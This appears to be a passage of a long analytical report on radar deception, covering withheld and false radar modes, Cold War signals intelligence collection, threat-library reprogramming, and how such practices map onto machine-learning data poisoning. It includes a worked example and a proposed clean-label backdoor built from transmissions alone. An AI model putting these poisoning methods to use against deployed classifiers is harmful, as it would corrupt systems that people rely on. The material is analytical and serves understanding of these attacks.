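Stealth aircraft may carry radar reflectors to hide their true signature, to be seen, or both, and a photograph of the reflectors can't show which. In August 2017, four F-35Bs carried reflectors when they joined two bombers in a show of force against North Korea. The Aviationist took this as a sign that the Americans wanted to protect the true signature, but they may also have wanted North Korea to see the aircraft. In September 2018, F-35Bs carried reflectors on a strike in Afghanistan, where the Taliban had no radars.

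The reflectors are also a weak form of false data. Anyone with a good camera can see them, and the press has described them for years. A competent analyst who recorded an F-35's echo on a peacetime flight would know that the reflectors produced most of it and would label it accordingly. The enemy would still lack the true signature, much as if it had been withheld. The record would become false only if a person or an automatic process filed the enlarged echo as the aircraft's normal one.

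On 28 February 2022, F-35s from the Utah wing that was collecting Russian radar signals flew over Poland without reflectors. According to The Aviationist, this was the first time anyone had spotted American or allied F-35s near enemy airspace without them. The crews had apparently decided that being ready to fight was worth the risk of exposing the jets' real radar echo. Russian radars within range could have measured it, but whether they did is unknown.

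Submarines provide a closer parallel to a deliberately altered emission. Navies identify submarines partly by the noise of their machinery, and they keep recordings for comparison. In The War Horse's *Cold War Operation Atrina When Nuclear Subs Reached US Coast*, a former American crew member describes meeting a Soviet spy ship, disguised as a fishing trawler, off Pearl Harbor. He says that whenever such ships tried to record them, his crew turned on noisy auxiliary equipment to cover the submarine's other sounds.

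This is one man's recollection, but he was on board and describes a regular practice. The crew made a real sound in peacetime because somebody was recording. It is less clear how this affected the Soviet Union's records. Its analysts may have recognised the extra noise and known the recording was spoiled, or they may have taken it for the submarine's usual sound and stored a false entry that would make a quiet boat harder to recognise on patrol. The crew member describes the aim as masking and makes no claim about planting a false entry.

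India has officially stated the same concern. iDEX, an Indian government scheme for developing defence technology, asked companies for "noise augmentation units" to mask a submarine's signature near friendly foreign navies. It explained that a submarine reveals its acoustic signature to the other ships during joint exercises. The request is unusually explicit evidence of motive, since its stated purpose is to protect a signature that others could record and keep. But it does not show that India has built the units or used them at sea.

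The deception with the clearest effect used a photograph rather than a radar or sound signal. When the US Air Force revealed the F-117, which had yet to see combat, it released a deceptive photograph of the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-117 and the Future of Stealth* reports that most attempts to work out the wing angle and exhaust arrangement from it were "wildly off the mark". Outsiders therefore got wrong measurements of a real system from an image its owner had supplied, though this does not show that Soviet intelligence made the same mistakes. Anyone could also correct these mistakes after seeing the aircraft from a better angle, whereas an enemy may have no chance to compare a false radar mode with the real one until a war begins.

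### Why false radar modes may be rare

Secrecy may explain why there is no publicly known case of a military sending out misleading radar signals in peacetime, and it may also hide successful uses of reserve modes. American doctrine on deception is broad enough to cover the practice. In 2012 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed deception, electronic masking and wartime reserve modes as separate activities, so American planners had official names for misleading an enemy with a signal, hiding a signal and saving one for war. Neither fact shows that the United States has misled anyone with radar signals in peacetime.

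Militaries may also have had little reason to send misleading radar signals in peacetime. Solomon explains that American deception doctrine aims to get particular commanders to do, or fail to do, a particular thing. A decoy fleet fits this well because the enemy sends aircraft after it within hours or days, and the deceiver can see that the trick is working. A false radar mode might sit in the enemy's library for 20 years before it influenced anyone's decision, and the deceiver might never learn whether the enemy believed it.

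Keeping a signal secret is simpler than sending a misleading one. For signals designed to be hard to intercept, Solomon recommends saving certain critical capabilities for war and using them sparingly even then. He also warns that using decoys and jamming near an enemy's scouts during a crisis can reveal tricks too early. A force that transmits an elaborate false radar mode while an enemy is listening takes a similar risk, because it shows the enemy what its transmitters can do.

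The armed forces that wrote about deception did not always practise it, either. A U.S. Army field manual written about 40 years after the Second World War recalled a general's wartime advice that soldiers should study deception in peacetime, and said that the army had "unfortunately" not done so.

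## How have intelligence services uncovered hidden or false signals?

An intelligence service that only listens can record only what the other side chooses to transmit. During the Cold War, intelligence services also learned about radars by flying aircraft at defended borders, sending out a drone for missiles to destroy, carrying off a whole radar station and recruiting an engineer who worked on new designs.

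### Ferret flights

A ferret flight approaches or crosses a hostile border so that its crew can record the air defence radars that respond. American bombers attacking the Soviet Union would have needed to know where the radars and missiles were. MiGFlug's *Ferret Missions*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, explains that finding out meant flying close enough for the Soviets to switch their radars on. American intelligence had almost nothing to put on a map of Soviet targets in 1945, but the map was full by the late 1980s. *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a National Security Agency history, names airborne reconnaissance as one of the most important sources for the map.

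The Soviet Union did the same to the United States. Electronics (1964), an American magazine, described a Soviet bomber near Alaska with radio operators in its midsection. One of them recognised an American search radar by a beep that came five times a minute, once for each sweep of the beam. Another heard the squeal of a tracking radar, whose pulses come fast enough to sound like a continuous note. Signal X in the earlier example, with 250 microseconds between pulses, would sound at 4,000 hertz. The article names one of the Soviet operators, so the scene is probably a reconstruction, but it shows how a trained listener could tell radars apart by ear.

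Aircrew died on these flights. *FERRET* (2010), an anonymous blog entry, reports that 12 aircraft and 69 crew were lost on flights into Soviet airspace between 1945 and 2000, and that 81 more Americans died in incidents involving North Korea and China. MiGFlug reports at least 31 aircraft shot down, perhaps because its figure includes flights elsewhere. Neither source is strong, so the exact toll is uncertain.

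A ferret flight can expose a radar that its crew normally keeps switched off. It can also expose a withheld mode if the crew believes a real attack has begun and uses every mode it has. But it is a poor way to expose a false mode, because the crew still decides what to transmit. A crew that expects regular reconnaissance flights can transmit the same training mode every time.

Intelligence services can also miss a radar that is transmitting openly. On 30 May 1939, the German airship Graf Zeppelin flew up the North Sea to the Shetland Islands to search for British radar. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ferret mission*, British radar tracked the airship all the way there and back. The Germans' receiving equipment was not working properly, and they doubted that British radar was good enough to track aircraft.

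Distance gave the Soviet Union another way to hide signals, because aircraft flying along the border could not pick up radars deep inside the country. A US Navy satellite system that operated from July 1960 to August 1962 was meant to collect information on air defence radars that these aircraft could not observe, according to an official summary published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. Once the satellites were operating, a radar crew could no longer rely on distance to hide a test of a secret mode, though it could still stop transmitting when it expected a satellite to pass.

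Intelligence services also tried to learn more from each recording. Nance's *Quality ELINT*, an article the CIA has declassified, distinguishes routine collection, which locates radars and records their general characteristics, from precision measurement, which aims to show how well a radar can detect and track aircraft and how vulnerable it is to countermeasures. The CIA needed such information for the OXCART, a spy plane it wanted to make invisible to Soviet radar. According to a paper from the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO, 2014), the designers could not say how small the plane's radar echo had to be until they knew how good the Soviet radars were.

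Precision measurement might also help analysts detect a false mode. A crew can change a radar's pulse pattern at will, but it cannot easily change the size of the antenna or the transmitter's maximum power. If a large, powerful radar only ever used a mode suited to short ranges, analysts would have reason to suspect that it had another, though they would not know what that mode was.

### Drawing fire

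Some signals are transmitted only after a missile is launched. According to Nalty's *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, an American reconnaissance aircraft had picked up a radar signal from an SA-2 battery on 24 July 1965, the day an SA-2 first shot down a US Air Force Phantom over North Vietnam. It was the second such interception in two days. The Americans could therefore already detect the radar, but they had much less information about what happened after launch, when the ground station steers the missile by radio commands and the missile's fuze transmits its own signal. The fuze uses the echo to detect when the target is close enough, then detonates the warhead. An aircraft near enough to record the fuze's signal is therefore likely to be destroyed.

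The US Air Force solved this problem with a drone, the Ryan Model 147E, in an operation called United Effort. The drone carried receivers, a radio link to a crewed aircraft, and a device that strengthened its radar echo so that missile crews would notice it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that the Air Force sent three of these drones to Vietnam and that the equipment in all three overheated and failed on their first missions.

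After engineers in the United States modified the equipment, a drone flew into North Vietnam on 13 February 1966 and drew at least one missile. According to The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers Into Giving Up Their Secrets*, the drone picked up the fuze signal and relayed it to an EB-66 electronic warfare aircraft just before the missile destroyed the drone. But Weapons and Warfare says the drone detected the command signal that guides the missile. Both accounts may be right, since an aircraft under attack would be exposed to both signals, but neither is a primary source.

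Live fire can expose both a withheld radar mode and a false one. A crew that wants to hit its target has a strong reason to use the mode it trusts, and analysts can compare that mode with their peacetime recordings. The SA-2's crews had not deliberately saved the fuze signal for war, so United Effort shows only that recording live fire can recover signals that routine listening never would.

This method works only if someone is willing to shoot, which usually means that the war has already started. A crew that suspects a trick can also use an ordinary radar mode to fire at a lone, conspicuous aircraft and save its best mode for the bombers. But the Soviet Union, which had designed the SA-2, could not make that decision for every crew. Once it had exported the missile, protecting the missile's secrets depended partly on when Soviet allies chose to fire.

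### Capturing and buying radars

Soviet exports also gave Israel the chance to capture a radar. In December 1969, during the fighting along the Suez Canal, Israel found a new Egyptian radar station at Ras Ghareb and decided to bomb it. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The War of Attrition*, commanders stopped the aircraft shortly before take-off because someone had suggested capturing the station instead. Planning began on 24 December, and the raid, Operation Rooster 53, began on 26 December. The soldiers practised on radars that Israel had captured in the 1967 war. Israel had just received its first CH-53s, the only helicopters it thought could lift the station, which weighed an estimated 7 tons. The helicopters carried it back to Israel.

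The station was a P-12, a Soviet early-warning radar. Engineers with such a radar in a workshop can switch it on, try each setting and measure signals that its crew may never have transmitted. This was especially useful with older radars. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, explains that the hardware of early radars tightly limited their signals. Before components became small enough, some crews had to swap circuit boards to change the waveform. An unused switch position or a spare board could therefore reveal a reserve mode.

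Capturing a radar is therefore a good way to expose a withheld mode. It exposes a false mode only indirectly, because engineers can learn from the equipment what the radar can transmit but not how its crew plans to fight. If they find five modes and the threat library contains one, they know that the library is incomplete. They still have to work out which of the five the crew plans to use in combat, perhaps from manuals or prisoners.

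The owner of a captured radar also knows that it is gone. *Soviet Radars Disclose Clues to Doctrine*, a magazine article from the period, reported the raid, so the Soviet Union had good reason to assume that the P-12 was compromised and to change whatever it could. Buying a radar quietly avoids this problem, and the Department of the Air Force mentions testing exported systems as a possible source of data. But an exporter can leave its most secret modes out of the version it sells.

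An intelligence service also learns little about the next model of radar from a captured one. Israel had the P-12 for almost four years before the 1973 war but still could not jam the newer SA-6.

### Recruiting an insider

An insider can provide information about a radar before it transmits. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet military design laboratory, specialised in airborne radar. TheJournal.ie, an Irish news site, reports that between 1979 and 1985 he met CIA officers in Moscow 21 times and passed them technical information and schematics. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), which a retired CIA officer wrote using the agency's classified files, describes a huge volume of intelligence on Soviet military research over more than seven years. He wanted revenge for what History News Network's *What Made This Man Betray His Country?* calls a dark chapter of Soviet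 history.

Design documents can expose both withheld and false modes. They may describe a setting that no crew has ever used in the open, and may explain what each setting is for. An analyst who reads that a mode is only for training will not mistake it for one meant for combat. But a designer may not know which modes commanders will choose years later. The published accounts of Tolkachev concern Soviet radar in general, so they are better evidence of how much an insider can reveal than of whether he exposed any particular reserve mode.

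An adversary may plant an insider or let a genuine one find false documents, so the United States had to check what Tolkachev supplied. In *Verifying Tolkachev*, Keeler describes work led by an American military officer that helped to confirm it. Keeler also credits the documents with redirecting American defence spending and saving more than a billion dollars in procurement. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure because the CIA's operational files remain classified.

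### Who updates the library

A newly discovered signal helps a pilot only after the new values reach the aircraft. The Department of the Air Force's manual sets out who does what. Suppose an American aircraft's warning receiver has failed to identify signal Z, the tracking radar's reserve mode in the earlier example.

The specialists in San Antonio may flag the signal, but flying units can also start the process. In the wing that flies U-2 reconnaissance aircraft from Beale Air Force Base, for instance, an electronic warfare specialist reviews crews' comments and mission reports for signs of deficient equipment. The wing can then send an operational change request to its major command, the headquarters responsible for that type of aircraft. The command checks the request and assigns it to a reprogramming centre.

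The centre can then ask the National Security Agency, or a production centre that studies foreign weapons for one of the armed services, whether the radar has really changed. Analysts would naturally suspect a reserve mode at this stage, because they can compare the recording with captured equipment and stolen documents. The Army depends on similar help. A member of its reprogramming team says in the U.S. Army's *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* that the team gets its overview of the threats from the Defense Intelligence Agency and their signatures from the production centres.

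The Air Force's reprogramming centres start work before the analysts answer. This saves time when signal Z is real and aircraft are in danger, but it also makes a misleading emission more likely to enter the library before anyone has finished checking it.

Meanwhile, engineers at the centre test how the change affects each type of equipment. They may decide to do nothing, advise crews to change their tactics, write new data or software, or modify or replace the hardware. For signal Z, new data might be enough. The centre tells the units what is wrong and recommends temporary measures, so a pilot may learn to stay away from the source of a signal displayed as unknown days before the receiver can identify it.

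If new data is needed, the centre sends the file to the units. In an emergency, it sends the file before checking that it works with the equipment that loads it onto aircraft. The major command, or the electronic warfare staff running the air campaign, then permits but does not order the units to install it, so a commander still decides which version to load. Ground crews install the file, and the unit reports back within 72 hours of finishing.

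### How fast the updates are

In an emergency, the Air Force's reprogramming centre works around the clock, and its official goal is to release a change within 24 hours. For an urgent change, usually in a crisis, the goal is for units to receive it within 72 hours. Both periods start only after somebody has validated the need for the change, so they exclude the time it takes to find and understand the signal.

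Vedula and colleagues interviewed the people who do the work about how long each step takes. They defined the best case as an emergency update to the library data for a single radar or jammer, and the worst case as a low-priority change with several delays. The times are estimates, not measurements, and date from 2021.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
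| Analyse the signal | 1 hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Gather and study intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write new library data | Within 1 week | 6 months | Intelligence never found |
| Test the update (F-16) | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The times in the table can't be added together, because an emergency update can't go through nine months of testing, but they do show which steps are slow. Loading the file takes two or three days, while collecting the signal can take years, because the Air Force needs the right sensor in the right place when the enemy decides to transmit. Vedula and colleagues also found that emergency updates are quick partly because they often use existing intelligence, for example from another region, but no such intelligence exists for a reserve mode that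 has been kept secret.

Since then, the Air Force has reported much faster updates. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which now runs most of this reprogramming, set out to send updates within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat anywhere in the world, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). At a conference in June 2024, its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said the wing was close to this goal or already meeting it for most of its systems. *US Air Force Nears Breakthrough in Rapid Electronic Warfare Updates* (2024), a blog report of his remarks, adds that the wing could update more than half of its 70 systems in three hours. Koslov also said he expected "perpetual novelty" from adversaries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*.

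Koslov was reporting on his own wing, and he did not say which systems met the target. Breaking Defense judged that these were probably the modern systems, because some older equipment needs a lot of custom work for each change. The best public example is a test with an E-3G radar surveillance aircraft. The US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that a squadron on the ground processed the aircraft's data, corrected the deficiencies and sent back an updated file within an hour.

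Exercises also tend to begin after the hardest part, which is finding a new emitter and deciding that it matters. In Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the wing practised round-the-clock reprogramming for a complex new emitter, but the exercise opened with an emergency request for updated data, so someone had already done both.

Koslov's successor told DefenseScoop (2024) that three hours was still not fast enough. According to Breaking Defense (2025), an update could take weeks to months during the Cold War, when a signal had to go back to a laboratory, but updates are now needed in days or even hours. Vedula and colleagues think even this will be too slow against the most advanced radars, because a software-defined radar can produce a waveform that nobody has recorded and switch to another moments later. They conclude that aircraft will have to adapt within seconds to minutes, which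 leaves no time to send a recording home.

### Evidence that the owner does not control

Faster library updates give an enemy less time to benefit from a radar mode it has kept secret, but they don't show whether a recorded mode is false. If analysts have the wrong mode on file, an efficient system will deliver it to every aircraft within hours. A program trained on the same recordings would learn the same mistake.

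To discover the mistake, analysts need evidence about the radar that does not depend on what its owner chose to transmit. Captured transmitters and stolen drawings are fully independent of that choice. Live fire provides partly independent evidence, because the crew still selects the mode but suffers for choosing a bad one. Ferret flights near a border provide the least independent evidence, because they influence when a crew transmits but leave it free to decide what to transmit. In the 2022 F-35 case, too, the pilots knew they were looking at an SA-20 only because other intelligence had located one there.

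A side that wants its false mode to keep deceiving the enemy must therefore protect the real equipment, its manuals and its designers as well as its transmissions, and prevent its allies from using the real mode too early. Software may make part of this easier. An old radar's circuits produce its secret modes, so an enemy that captures the radar also gets the circuits. The owner of a software-defined radar can store the wartime program elsewhere until it is needed, so an enemy that captured the radar intact would still have to find the program or someone who had worked on it.

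## Which of these practices counts as poisoning training data?

If an enemy trains a classifier on intercepted radar signals, a misleading emission poisons its training data. Keeping a radar mode secret does not, strictly speaking, because every recording is still genuine and the data set is only incomplete. The distinction matters to a defender, who can search a data set for false examples but not for examples that nobody recorded. However, missing examples can cause a classifier to make as many mistakes as false examples do.

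### The kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples. It divides poisoning attacks mainly by the attacker's goal.

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, until its owner can no longer use it. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, so a spam filter that trained on it began to block genuine messages.

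Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for only a few chosen inputs. A variant called subpopulation poisoning changes them for a whole group of inputs that share some features. Engineers usually notice availability poisoning because it lowers the model's overall accuracy, which a targeted attack may hardly affect.

Backdoor poisoning trains a system to associate a trigger with a class. Chen, Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), using a pair of reading glasses as one trigger. They added pictures containing the glasses to the training data, labelled with a chosen person's name, and the trained system identified other people who wore the glasses as that person. With this kind of trigger, about 50 planted pictures among some 600,000 genuine ones were enough for the attack to succeed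 more than 90 per cent of the time.

An attack is "clean-label" if the attacker can change the content of the training examples but not their labels. Any of these attacks can be clean-label. This limit is common with malicious software, because attackers can submit files to a shared database but antivirus programs label them. Radar is similar because the crew decides what to transmit, but the enemy's analysts label the signal with the radar they think sent it.

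Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because an attacker needs some control over the training process. Their few real cases involve systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them, such as Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to corrupt with millions of emails. A radar's owner may have more control than those attackers, who sent only part of Gmail's incoming mail, because the owner may have transmitted every signal in the peacetime recordings of that radar.

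### Where the radar practices fit

| Radar practice | What enters the enemy's training data | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a real mode | Genuine signals, with one mode missing | Distribution shift |
| Transmitting a false mode in peacetime | Unrepresentative signals under the right radar's name | Clean-label poisoning, usually targeted |
| Imitating another type of radar | Signals that analysts may file under the wrong name | Label spoofing |
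| Switching to a reserve mode in war | Nothing, because training is over | Evasion, loosely |

Evasion means changing an input after training so that the model misclassifies it. Using a reserve mode fits the term loosely, because researchers usually study small changes and a reserve mode can be very different from the radar's ordinary signal.

### Withholding and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Withholding a reserve mode causes it because the model trains on ordinary modes and then receives signals from the reserve mode in war. It can also happen without an adversary, for instance when a radar gets a new component.

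*Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) considers an adversary who replaces some of the training examples but has to choose a strategy before seeing the sample, and notes that researchers often call this the distributional shift setting. A force that plans a false radar mode years ahead, without access to the enemy's files, is in much the same position. Poisoning and distribution shift therefore overlap, because distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data a system later encounters, and poisoning is one way to cause it.

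A stronger objection to excluding withholding is that an attacker can mislead a model by omission alone. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) studied an adversary who could hide values but could not alter or invent records, perhaps because each sensor signed its data cryptographically. The victim was trying to learn which variables caused which others, and assumed that the hidden values were missing for innocent reasons.

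The adversary chose a false causal model close to the true one, then revealed values more often when they were relatively more common under the false model than under the true one. The remaining data looked like a fair sample from the false model, so the victim's software learned the wrong causes. The attack also deceived some learning methods that did not fit its design assumptions. In a later paper, *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and Yener (2024) hid less than 20 per cent of the data and made statistically significant variables appear insignificant.

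The 2023 paper describes this as poisoning, although it does not fit NIST's definition. The adversary chose which individual values to hide in order to shape the remaining data, whereas a force with an ordinary reserve mode hides that mode and otherwise trains normally. But a force whose radar had several real modes could transmit only those that gave the most misleading impression. The enemy's recordings would all be genuine and correctly labelled, but the collection as a whole would still be a deception. Neither paper tested classifiers of radar signals, so they show that the attack is possible in principle but not how well it would work against such classifiers.

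### Misleading emissions and clean labels

When a missile radar transmits a false mode in peacetime, an analyst who labels the recording with that radar's name labels it correctly, because the signal came from that radar. Checking the labels would therefore find no errors.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on industrial plants. Operators often retrain attack-detection software on data from the running plant because the plant's normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining, so that the software later fails to detect a real attack that produces the same signals. Like a radar crew, the attacker can do this without touching the stored files.

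A closer parallel is the practice of adding faint patterns to photographs before posting them, to stop companies from training on them. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. A model that trains on them learns the patterns instead of what the pictures show, and then performs badly on ordinary pictures. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) explains that many of the patterns act as shortcuts, which even a very simple model can link to the labels. A false pulse interval would be a shortcut too, because it would identify the radar in every peacetime recording and then disappear in war.

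The radar's owner has two advantages over the photographer. The photographer has to keep the pattern too faint to notice, whereas a false radar mode can be obvious as long as it is plausible. The photographer also has to leave the real picture underneath the pattern, whereas a recording of a false radar mode contains no wartime signal for a filter to recover. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter that removes fine detail defeats several earlier methods of protecting photographs, because the patterns are mostly in the fine detail and the shapes survive. The paper also presents a method that resists such filtering.

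A misleading emission of this kind is usually targeted poisoning. It is meant to make the enemy's classifier misidentify one radar in war, and the classifier should still recognise most others. Availability poisoning would require a force to vary the signals of many of its radars so widely that they overlapped with one another.

Imitating another type of radar is different because the label itself may be wrong. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) studies this problem in Android apps and calls it label spoofing. An attacker adds a fragment of known malicious code to a harmless app, which stays harmless. Antivirus programs recognise the fragment and label the app malicious, and developers who trust the label then train on it. The attacker causes the error without changing the label directly. Similarly, analysts who identified radars by signal alone could mislabel a missile radar that copied a navigation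 radar's signal. With a photograph of the site, they might label it correctly.

### Why a reserve mode is not a backdoor trigger

A reserve mode can look like a backdoor, since a force keeps an unusual signal secret and uses it at a chosen moment to defeat the enemy's classifier. The reserve signal and the backdoor's trigger also both have to be rare. Vassilev and colleagues note that frequent triggers in normal use would make the model's users suspicious.

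A reserve mode differs from a trigger because the enemy's training data contains no examples of it. Chen and colleagues had to choose a trigger and a target class, and then plant examples that linked them. Such a trigger works only if the enemy has recorded it and trained on it. A reserve mode is useful because the enemy has never recorded it. The enemy's classifier has not been trained on the signal, so its answer depends on where the boundaries between other signals lie, and may even be correct.

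A force could try to build a real backdoor using transmissions alone. Salmi and Bogucka (2026) came close in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, which used simulated radio signals. They made a transmitter's amplifier distort some signals, so the trigger was present before anyone recorded them. But they also changed those signals' labels, which a radar crew could not do in an enemy's database.

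A clean-label version would avoid that problem. In peacetime, the force could add an extra short pulse to many of its navigation radars' signals, which the enemy would correctly label as navigation radar. In war, it would add the same pulse to its missile radars' signals. If the enemy's classifier had learned to associate the pulse with navigation radars, it might misidentify the missile radars. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than other backdoors, but a navigation radar transmits constantly and could supply plenty.

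### A worked example

A small invented example, using only the pulse repetition interval, shows how these practices change a classifier's output. Harmless radar B has an average interval of 600 microseconds. Missile radar A will use 480 microseconds in war but has never transmitted at that interval where the enemy could record it. Each radar's measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds, so about 95 per cent fall within 20 microseconds of its average.

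The enemy uses a nearest-mean classifier. During training, the classifier calculates the average interval of each radar's recordings. It then assigns each new signal to the radar with the closer average, so the boundary lies midway between the two averages. If *m* is the average of A's peacetime recordings, the boundary is at (*m* + 600)/2, and the classifier identifies any signal with a longer interval as B.

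Suppose A uses an ordinary mode at 400 in peacetime and withholds its wartime mode at 480. The classifier's boundary is at 500, two standard deviations above A's wartime average. Only 2.3 per cent of A's wartime signals fall above the boundary, so the classifier identifies A almost every time, even though it was not trained on the wartime mode.

If A's owner adds a false mode at 300 and uses it for half of the peacetime transmissions, A's average falls to 350 and the boundary to 475. The boundary is then just below the wartime average, so the classifier mistakes 69 per cent of wartime signals for the harmless radar's. If A transmits only at 300 in peacetime, the boundary falls to 450 and the error rate rises to 99.9 per cent.

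The table compares this classifier with two alternatives. A threat library stores each recorded mode and accepts any signal within 30 microseconds of a stored mode. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all the recordings and gives a new signal the label of the most similar one. The nearest-neighbour error rates are approximate because they depend on which signals the enemy happened to record.

| A's peacetime signals | Nearest-mean boundary (µs) | Nearest-mean: A mistaken for B | Nearest-neighbour: A mistaken for B | Threat library |
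|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 400 | 500 | 2.3% | About 3% | Unknown |
| Half at 300, half at 400 | 475 | 69% | About 3% | Unknown |
| All at 300 | 450 | 99.9% | Over 99% | Unknown |

The enemy would not discover the problem by testing on peacetime recordings, because the classifier fails only on signals that those tests do not contain. If the enemy's engineers checked the nearest-mean classifier on recordings they had set aside, it would identify practically all of them correctly in all three cases. In the worst case, A's test signals are near 300 and B's are near 600, both far from the boundary at 450.

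The results also don't depend on the owner's intentions. If 300 were A's normal training setting and nobody meant to deceive anyone, the classifier would still mistake 99.9 per cent of the wartime signals for B. By NIST's definition that would not be poisoning, because no adversary inserted or modified anything. The nearest-mean classifier identifies most wartime signals correctly if A's peacetime average is above 360, the value that puts the boundary exactly at 480, and gets most of them wrong if the average is below that.

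### How the type of model changes the result

The nearest-mean classifier is the easiest to mislead because every recording affects its average. When half of A's signals have an interval of 300 and half have 400, the classifier stores an average of 350, an interval A never transmitted. An engineer who noticed the two groups could store a separate average for each. That would move the boundary between A and B back to 500 and reduce the error to 2.3 per cent.

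A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't need this correction. The recordings at 300 don't affect how it classifies a signal at 480 because the recordings at 400 are closer. It fails only when the owner has also removed the recordings at 400.

The threat library never mistakes A for B in these cases, but it never identifies A either. When A's peacetime signals are all at 400, both trained classifiers do better than the library because they can generalize to a nearby signal. With a false mode, that same ability can lead a classifier to misidentify an unfamiliar signal it might otherwise have identified correctly, while a pilot with the library still sees an unknown radar.

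False data can also defeat the library. Suppose the same force owns radar B and makes it transmit half of its peacetime signals at 480. The enemy's analysts correctly record 480 as one of B's modes. When A switches to 480 in war, the library identifies 99.7 per cent of A's signals as B. The nearest-mean classifier makes this mistake less often, 84 per cent of the time, if A's peacetime signals are all at 400. The method resembles feature collision, a clean-label technique in which an attacker makes examples of one class look like a target from another. Deceiving a real library would be harder, because B would also have to match A's carrier frequency, pulse width and scan. The force would also have to transmit A's wartime interval openly in peacetime, although the enemy would record it as B's.

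Most modern signal classifiers are neural networks, which can learn more complicated boundaries than any of these methods. The example shows why the type of model matters, but its percentages do not predict how a neural network would perform.

### Replacing true examples and adding false ones

A deceiver gains most when false signals replace the true ones in the enemy's records. Suppose the enemy has recorded A's wartime mode, so that a share *f* of its recordings of A are false signals at 300 and the rest are wartime signals at 480. The nearest-mean boundary is then at 540 − 90*f*. With no false recordings, the classifier makes almost no errors. If half are false, it mistakes only 6.7 per cent of wartime signals for B. The error rate reaches 50 per cent when two-thirds are false and 98 per cent when nine-tenths are.

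Only the nearest-mean classifier can still fail after the enemy has recorded the true signal, if false recordings sufficiently outnumber true ones. A few true recordings near 480 are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the library needs only one correct entry.

Experiments with unlearnable photographs support the same conclusion. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) mixed altered pictures with clean ones, because in practice only some owners would protect theirs. When 10 to 30 per cent of the pictures were altered, the paper's own method reduced accuracy only slightly. The model learned little from the altered pictures but could still learn from the clean ones.

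Mathematical results suggest that replacing data is not always much more powerful than adding it. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied how many samples the best test needs to decide which of two known distributions produced a set of data when an adversary can corrupt a limited share of it. Up to a constant factor, overcoming the replacement of a given share of the data took no more samples than overcoming false data added at twice that rate. Removing data was about as damaging as adding it, which gives withholding more importance than NIST's definition does.

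The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the limit on the corruption and uses the best possible test. If the analyst slightly underestimates the limit, the test can fail completely in some cases, no matter how much data the analyst has. The nearest-mean classifier in the example is far from the best possible test, and its designers assume that none of the data is false.

A radar's owner can corrupt a much larger share of the data on that radar than results in learning theory usually allow for. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the share of corrupted examples roughly sets a minimum for the error rate that any method can guarantee. They compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who sees them all and chooses which to corrupt. A radar's owner normally cannot see the enemy's collection, so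 it knows less than the adversary who chooses. But it may control every recording of its radar, so the corruption rate can be 100 per cent for the radar that matters even when it is low across the whole database.

That also limits the usual remedy of finding and deleting false examples. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) points out that filtering leaves nothing to train on if an attacker has altered every training example. It recommends adversarial training instead, which prepares a model for small changes to its inputs. In this example, a move from 300 to 480 microseconds is 18 standard deviations, far too large to count as a small change.

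## How do trained signal classifiers fare on unseen or manipulated signals?

Classifiers that correctly identify almost every familiar radar signal can do much worse when a radar changes its signal or a new radar appears. Letting a classifier label signals "unknown" catches many of these cases, but not all. Researchers have also poisoned signal and radar-image classifiers, though the attackers in their experiments had more access to the training data than a radar crew would. Most of the experiments are small or use simulated signals, and results for classifiers in military service are generally not public.

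### Letting a classifier answer "unknown"

A classifier without a "none of these" option has to give every signal one of the names it was trained on. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026), in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, trained neural networks on seven drones and eight types of ground signal, three of which were simulated radar waveforms. Both of their standard networks identified the three radar waveforms every time. These networks would have given a fourth waveform one of the existing names, so a perfect score on known signals doesn't show how a classifier will treat a reserve mode.

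Open-set recognition is classification with the added option of labeling a signal "unknown". Most methods check how well a new signal fits the training examples. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, for instance, fit a mixture of bell curves to the features that their network computes from the training signals, and reject any signal whose features fit the curves badly.

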